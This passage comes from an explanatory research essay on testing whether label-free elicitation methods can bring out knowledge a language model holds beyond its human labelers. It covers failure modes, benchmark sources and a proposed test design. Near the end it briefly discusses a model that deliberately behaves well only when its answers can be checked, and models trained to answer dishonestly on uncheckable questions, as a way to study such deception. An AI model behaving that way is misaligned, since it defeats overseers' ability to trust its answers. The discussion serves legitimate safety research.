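**Political leaning.** The researchers used LIAR, a collection of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, because its labels for accuracy and political leaning are separate and uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method mostly followed political leaning, as it should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except a group that combined many probes still matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels.

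The 8-billion-parameter model probably hadn't learned whether many of the statements were true, which may explain some of these failures. Missing knowledge doesn't explain the result of the professor test, since the same model did better on the same math problems without the added sentence.

The combined probes that worked on LIAR failed on a collection of news-site comments. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting followed toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely. No method was reliable on both datasets, and researchers without labels wouldn't have known which one to trust.

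**Questions without a factual answer.** The researchers mixed math solutions with political value judgments, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the math and uncertain about the politics. They measured this with

relative confidence = ½ × variance of the math scores / variance of all the scores

where the two kinds of question have equal weight. If the scores for both kinds are distributed in the same way, the result is 50 percent. If the average scores are equal but the math scores are spread three times as widely, it is 90 percent. Every label-free and easy-to-hard method scored below 60 percent, even though some were good at telling correct math solutions from incorrect ones.

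Some methods got low scores because they had learned to separate math from politics. Others treated political values as facts. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a blog post about the study, reports that bootstrapped prompting marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

**Unbalanced data.** Benchmarks often contain equal numbers of true and false items, but dangerous behavior may be rare in real data. The researchers trained methods to detect malicious sequences of computer commands when 99 or 100 percent of the training examples were safe. They measured how often each method rated a safe sequence above a malicious one. Guessing would score 50 percent. Only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded 75 percent, reaching 87 percent with a 70-billion-parameter model but 67 percent with an 8-billion-parameter one.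 On GSM8K, CCS did worse when trained only on correct solutions, but not when trained only on incorrect ones.

Combining several probes, or combining label-free training with easy labeled data, helped in some of these tests but not consistently. The researchers did not test fine-tuning, so ICM's fine-tuned models might do better. But they used labels to choose the probes' directions and the layer they read, so the probes might do worse in real use.

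### When labelers and models share a popular belief

With noisy gold labels, following the wrong pattern can raise a method's score. Suppose a test has 1,000 claims, and 100 of them are mislabeled because all the labelers shared a popular misconception. One method follows popular belief and the other follows the truth, and each gets 810 of the 900 correctly labeled claims right.

| Method | Right on the 100 mislabeled claims | Right on the other 900 | Score | Real accuracy |
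|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows popular belief | 0 | 810 | 91% | 81% |
| Follows the truth | 100 | 810 | 81% | 91% |

The less accurate method scores 10 points higher because some of its errors match errors in the test labels and so count as correct. Researchers who used this score to choose a prompt, a layer or a stopping point would also select for the misconception.

This could happen because base models learn from human writing, where a popular mistake may appear more often than its correction. If labels that follow the mistake are also coherent, neither part of ICM's score would penalize them. Scrambling the gold labels wouldn't reveal the problem, because ICM never used them.

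TruthfulQA offers some evidence in ICM's favor. The benchmark's gold labels are meant to contradict popular misconceptions, so a method that followed them would score badly. ICM's score of 90.9 percent suggests that the truth, or at least the tone of a careful correction, was more salient to the 70-billion-parameter model than the myths were. But these myths are well known, and the model's training data probably included many corrections of them. The result is much weaker evidence about mistakes that the labelers and most other writers have not yet noticed.

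## Building a test that can show knowledge its labelers lack

To show that a model knows something its labelers don't, researchers need test labels from a source other than the labelers' judgment. Otherwise, a model loses points for correcting the labelers' mistakes. Better labels can come from written records, later events, better-informed experts, formal proofs or facts researchers planted in the model. Each source suits different tasks and supports a different claim.

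### Facts on record

Of the tasks on which ICM beats people, only author gender has test labels that don't depend on anyone's opinion. The labels are the bloggers' own statements of their gender, recorded in the Blog Authorship Corpus. Wen and colleagues used the freelancing site Upwork to hire five native speakers with extensive reading and writing experience, who labeled 48 training items and 100 test items. The labeled training items then served as examples in a prompt, and the labels on the test items were used to estimate human skill.

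| Source of the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Annotators, 48 training items | 53.8% |
| Annotators, 100 test items | 60% |
| Base model without examples, original study | about 65% |
| Base model without examples, replication | about 75% |
| Model given GPT-4o's labels | 77.0% |
| Model given ICM's labels | 79.7% |
| Model given gold labels | 80.5% |

With 100 items, the annotators' 60 percent is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so luck can't explain ICM's lead of nearly 20 points. But the lead is probably over the average annotator, not the group. The 53.8 percent score on 48 items appears to be an average across five people, since it matches 129 correct labels out of 240. With one answer per item, the closest possible score is 54.2 percent, from 26 correct answers. If the 60 percent is also an average and the annotators err independently, a majority vote of the five would be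 right about 68 percent of the time, still well below ICM's score.

The result shows that the model picks up clues in the writing that these five people missed. It is weaker evidence about ICM, given the base model's score without examples in the replication by Shrivastava and colleagues. Random labels in the prompt lowered that score, but one round of using the model's own answers as examples was enough to match gold labels.

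Records have weaknesses too. Some bloggers may have misreported their gender, and a model may have seen the posts alongside the bloggers' profiles during pre-training. Wen and colleagues argue that such contamination is unlikely on their other tasks, partly because the base models scored close to chance without examples. That argument doesn't apply to the blog task, where the base model did much better than chance.

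### Later outcomes

A model can't have memorized the answer to a question that nobody could answer when its training ended. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues used this idea to build BrainBench, a test they describe in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024). Neuroscientists rewrote 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023 so that each gave a different result, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases". The task was to pick the original from each pair.

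Fifteen language models averaged 81.4 percent, and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4 percent. On the fifth of answers where people rated their own expertise highest, the human score was 66.2 percent. Because the test uses a sample of 200 items, the models' average is uncertain by about 5 points either way, much less than the 18-point gap.

BrainBench is close to a test of unsupervised elicitation, because the models received no task labels. Luo and colleagues measured how well the model predicted each version and counted the better-predicted one as its answer. Base models did slightly better than models trained for chat.

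Some of the abstracts could still have entered the models' training data early, for example as preprints. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorized them, and the models did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones. A small model the researchers trained from scratch, without preprints or any test abstracts, also beat the experts. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed between the two versions, so they were using the description of the study and not just spotting awkward edits.

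The labels record what the scientists published, which a later study could overturn. Scientists also write the opening of an abstract after they know the results, so it may contain hints that wouldn't exist before the experiment. The 15 models' results aren't independent evidence, because the models tend to find the same items hard. The correlation in item difficulty averaged 0.75 between two models, compared with 0.15 between a model and the experts.

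Small samples are another common problem. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) compared a system with human experts at predicting which of two AI research ideas had performed better in published experiments. The system was right on 29 of 45 pairs (64.4 percent), and a majority vote of five experts was right on 22 (48.9 percent). If the system's errors were unrelated to the experts', the two would give different answers on about 23 pairs, and chance alone would give one of them a lead of seven or more about a fifth of the time.

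The system also learned from 6,000 pairs labeled with their outcomes, so it is not a label-free method, but the test set could help in studying one. It has 1,585 pairs. Reviewers checked random samples of 400 in four rounds, and the rate of wrong labels fell from 11 to 2.5 percent. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) collects a larger set of 11,488 labeled pairs from public leaderboards.

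Forecasting competitions use events outside science. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But the human forecasts date from 2024. The institute's earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, explains that the newest models and the original superforecasters had answered none of the same questions, so the comparison depends on adjusting for question difficulty.

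People and AI systems answered the same questions in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament. AI systems finished first, second and fifth in September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. According to the article, the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only four months.

Even when the labels are events, the questions can contain human judgment. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen, and forecasters are given the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that 442 forecasters had scored worse than that price and that none had clearly beaten it after a correction for the 527 forecasters tested. A system could therefore score well by repeating what the crowd already believed, and it would have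 to beat the price to show knowledge that the crowd lacks.

Outcomes also depend partly on luck. If every event in a test has a 70 percent chance of happening, the best possible forecaster is right only 70 percent of the time. Such a test needs many questions, and researchers may have to wait months or years for the answers.

### Better-informed experts

Many tasks have no record or later event to check answers against, but some people know much more about them than others. Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) proposed a type of experiment called sandwiching, which places a model between a less skilled group of people and a group of experts. The less skilled group tries to get good answers from the model without help from the experts, who judge the results only at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get reliable health advice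 from a model, and doctors would then assess it.

A label-free method fits this design easily. Researchers would train one model on non-experts' labels and another on labels it produced itself, then score both against the experts' labels.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version with 100 questions from each of two tests. One was MMLU, a set of exam questions that Gema and colleagues later audited. The other was about short stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes per question. People who could consult a chatbot scored about 10 points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

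The time limit is an easy way to create a gap in knowledge. A reader who is a non-expert after five minutes can be an expert after an hour, and there is little doubt that the later answers are better. This method works for any task where researchers can withhold a document.

Bowman and colleagues' results also depend on who counts as a non-expert. Each task had five participants, and the researchers excluded one from each because that person did far better unaided than the other four and beat the model. On MMLU, the excluded participant scored 84 percent unaided and the other four averaged 57 percent, so including all five would have raised the average to about 62 percent. The exclusion made sense for studying people who know less than the model, but in a test of whether a model knows more than its labelers, it would remove the best evidence against the claim.

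GPQA has a large and well-measured gap between experts and non-experts. Experts matched the writer's answer on 65 percent of its graduate-level science questions, while skilled people from other fields managed 34 percent. Guessing among the four options would give 25 percent. The non-experts could search the web, spent more than half an hour on a typical question and could earn large bonuses for correct answers, so lack of effort doesn't explain their low score. A dataset of this quality is expensive to build, and GPQA cost about $120,000.

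Beating GPQA's non-experts shows that a model has knowledge they couldn't find in half an hour, but not that it has any the experts lack. Where the experts are wrong, a model that answers correctly loses points, as with any other gold label. Sandwiching also stops working once no group of people is better than the model.

### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, a computer can check an answer that no expert knew. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, on November 20, 2026. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude got far ahead of him near the end, in a statement quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is 17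 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Nobody had found a proof before, so no labeler could have supplied one, and the result meets the strictest standard for new knowledge. The check doesn't depend on how convincing a reader finds the argument. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture as mathematicians understand it. The audit of 50 published theorems showed that mistakes in such translations are common.

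A proof is very different from the true-or-false labels that ICM produces. Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so a model labeling it "true" in 2025 would have shown only that it agreed with them. Lean can also reject faulty steps while a model searches for a proof, effectively serving as a perfect labeler. The result shows what a model can do with a guide and a reliable checker, but unsupervised elicitation is meant for tasks that have neither.

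Formal proof can still supply test labels for a label-free method. Researchers could have the method label thousands of unproved statements, store its answers, and score them as proofs and disproofs appear. The score would cover only the statements that someone settles, which are probably easier than the rest.

### Planted knowledge

On most tests, a method can fail either because it didn't bring out the model's knowledge or because the model had no such knowledge. Researchers can tell these apart by putting the knowledge in the model themselves. *MechELK* (2026) uses 1,200 factual questions and "quirky" models, which other researchers had trained to give wrong answers while still knowing the right ones.

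Suppose a model answers discount problems correctly, except that it adds the 20 percent discount back whenever a certain name appears in the prompt. It is right 90 percent of the time without the name and 10 percent of the time with it. If a label-free method gets 70 percent right on prompts with the name, it has recovered 60 of the 80 points lost, or three-quarters of the model's hidden knowledge.

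This test is demanding for methods that follow whatever is most salient, because the model's usual answer is wrong. Researchers could also guarantee that labelers lack the knowledge it tests by inventing facts about an imaginary country, training a model on them, and using labelers who have never seen them.

Knowledge planted by training a model on invented facts may not resemble what the model learns from ordinary text. A few weeks of such training might store the facts in a form that is unusually easy or hard to find. A method that fails on planted knowledge has a clear problem, but one that succeeds still needs testing on knowledge the model learned from ordinary text.

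### What consistency checks can add

When no trusted answers exist, researchers can still look for contradictions. Suppose a model compares 200 pairs of replies, once in each order, and contradicts itself on 30 pairs. Exactly one answer in each contradictory pair is wrong, so at least 30 of the 400 answers are wrong. On each of the other 170 pairs, the model could be right both times or wrong both times. Its accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 7.5 to 92.5 percent.

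Labels can be consistent without being accurate. Wen and colleagues report that the annotators' labels in the blog task were perfectly consistent, although only 53.8 percent of those on the training items were right.

Consistency checks are especially weak as a test of ICM, which chooses labels partly because they don't contradict each other. A low rate of contradictions then shows only that the search found consistent labels. Researchers would learn more by checking rules that ICM never used, such as the rule that a claim should keep its label when reworded.

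Consistency rules can also distort a comparison if they apply to only one side. Wen, Si and colleagues showed the models each pair of research ideas in both orders and counted inconsistent predictions as wrong. GPT-4.1's score of 51.9 percent before training therefore doesn't necessarily mean it was guessing. If it contradicted itself on a fifth of the pairs, it was right on about 65 percent of the others. Human experts gave one answer per pair, so they couldn't lose points this way.

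### A design for the test

Whatever the source of the labels, the order of the steps matters:

1. **Measure the labelers.** Recruit the best people the claim is supposed to cover, give them time, tools and a reason to take care, and have several of them answer every item. Report the majority's accuracy as well as the average person's.
2. **Hide the stronger labels.** Someone outside the team should hold the records, outcomes or expert answers until the end. In a comment on her proposal, Cotra agreed that experts should be completely absent from training, including any data that comes from them.
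3. **Include items where popular belief is wrong.** Add an equal number where it is right, with similar subjects and wording. Otherwise, a model could do well by rejecting whatever most people think.
4. **Fix all choices beforehand.** These include the prompt, the consistency rules, the settings, the stopping point, the number of items and the reasons for excluding an annotator. Luo and colleagues did not register their plans in advance, which would have made a strong result stronger.
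5. **Compare the models on the items that labelers get wrong.** Report the other items separately, so that readers can see what any gain there costs elsewhere.

Because of the balance in the third step, a model that always follows popular belief gets half of the items right, and so does a model that always rejects it or guesses. A score reliably above 50 percent therefore means that the model can tell, at least some of the time, when most labelers are wrong.

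The correct and mistaken beliefs in the test also need to be equally common. If 95 percent of people hold the correct ones and only 70 percent hold the mistaken ones, a model could score well by labeling only the most common beliefs as true.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers have five people independently label each of 3,000 true-or-false claims that have recorded answers. On 2,700 of the claims, each labeler has an 80 percent chance of being right. The other 300 involve a popular misconception, and each labeler has only a 20 percent chance of being right on them.

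The majority will be wrong on about 283 of the misconceptions. It will also be wrong by chance on about 156 ordinary claims, so more than a third of the apparent misconceptions aren't real ones. A second panel of five can distinguish the two, because its majority will be wrong again on about 266 of the real misconceptions but on only 9 of the ordinary claims.

This selection also picks up errors in the recorded answers. If 1 percent of the recorded answers are wrong, that is 30 claims, and on most of them the labelers are right but appear to be wrong. About 24 of these claims would pass both panels and make up 8 percent of the selected group. Researchers should therefore check every selected claim against a second, independent source before they test any model. Otherwise, a model could lose points for correct answers on the items that matter most.

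The final test has 250 claims where popular belief is wrong and 250 where it is right. The table shows invented results for two models. The last column gives the accuracy each model would have on the original mix, where popular belief is wrong on a tenth of the claims.

| Source of the answers | Right where belief is wrong (of 250) | Right where belief is right (of 250) | Balanced test | Original mix |
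|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular belief | 0 | 250 | 50% | 90% |
| The opposite of popular belief | 250 | 0 | 50% | 10% |
| Human-trained model | 50 | 235 | 57% | 87% |
| Label-free model | 100 | 225 | 65% | 85% |

On 500 items, guessing has a standard error of 2.2 points, so both models score higher than luck can easily explain. Each has knowledge that most labelers lack. The human-trained model has it despite being trained on the labelers' answers, much as students in weak-to-strong experiments often outperform their supervisors.

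The label-free model leads by 40 items. If the two models gave different answers on 120 items, the split was 80 to 40, which would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. But on the original mix, the label-free model is slightly less accurate than the human-trained one, and both are less accurate than popular belief. An ordinary benchmark would have ranked the label-free method lower without revealing the knowledge it brought out. So a model can have knowledge that its labelers lack and still be less accurate than they are overall.

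A test with more items can detect smaller differences. If two models disagree on a quarter of the items, a 500-item test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap of about 6 points. A test would need about 3,100 items to have the same chance of detecting a gap of 2.5 points, the size of ICM's lead on Alpaca.

### Whether success carries over to questions nobody can check

All of these tests use questions whose answers someone can establish, but unsupervised elicitation is meant for questions whose answers nobody can. A method that passes the tests might still fail on those questions. Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice, where a failure could go unseen until it caused serious harm. They give the same warning about their own datasets, since real tasks may contain problems that no one has thought to test for.

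The balanced test reduces this worry but doesn't remove it. A model that reports what the labelers would say would score 50 percent, so the test rules it out. But a model could instead report what a better-informed person would say, such as a fact-checker or a specialist. That model would pass every test labeled by such experts, and it would repeat their mistakes.

Forecasting offers some evidence that ability doesn't always carry over. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 blog post, describes a test that the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year earlier. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, than on ordinary ones. People and AI systems have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5 percent chance that by the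 end of the year AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set that includes the Riemann hypothesis. Some experts regard these misses as one large correlated error, and others think the usual forecasting methods don't work for AI.

Cotra, who offers the main reply to the objection, argues that if a technique works in several fields, and for groups of people at several skill levels, there is no particular reason for it to stop working when the model becomes slightly better than the best people. This argument is good for small steps beyond human skill. Researchers could test a method against the labels of amateurs, then graduates, then leading specialists, and check whether its advantage persists as the labelers improve. The argument is weaker for a model far beyond any expert, because the last step is much larger than any that researchers have tested.

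*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* applies a similar idea during training. The model learns from the judgments of evaluators of different quality, along with information about how good each evaluator is, and is later prompted for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The same objection applies, because this method also assumes that the model will extend the trend from good evaluators to perfect ones.

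Another response is to make the tests more like the real task. In the comments on Shrivastava and colleagues' post, one reader worried that researchers would fix each new benchmark with the smallest change that worked. Another commenter replied that a method should solve most of the problem on realistic stress tests, including ones that other people built, without exploiting differences between the tests and real use. This second commenter would then be willing to use the method where solving 90 percent of the problem is helpful. That excludes uses where a single undetected failure could be disastrous.

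Simulated worlds can provide answers that are normally impossible to obtain in the real world, where only one history happens. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to study questions about cause and effect. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it again many times to measure what the decision caused. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that a game is easier to predict than the world, but suggests that the drop in accuracy from ordinary to causal questions may be similar in both.

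None of these replies deals with a model that deliberately behaves well when it can tell that people can check its answers, and Canavan and colleagues leave that case out of their study. Planted knowledge may be the best way to study it, because researchers could train a model to answer honestly on checkable questions and dishonestly on others, while secretly keeping the correct answers to both. If a method recovered the truth only on the checkable questions, the researchers would see that it had failed.
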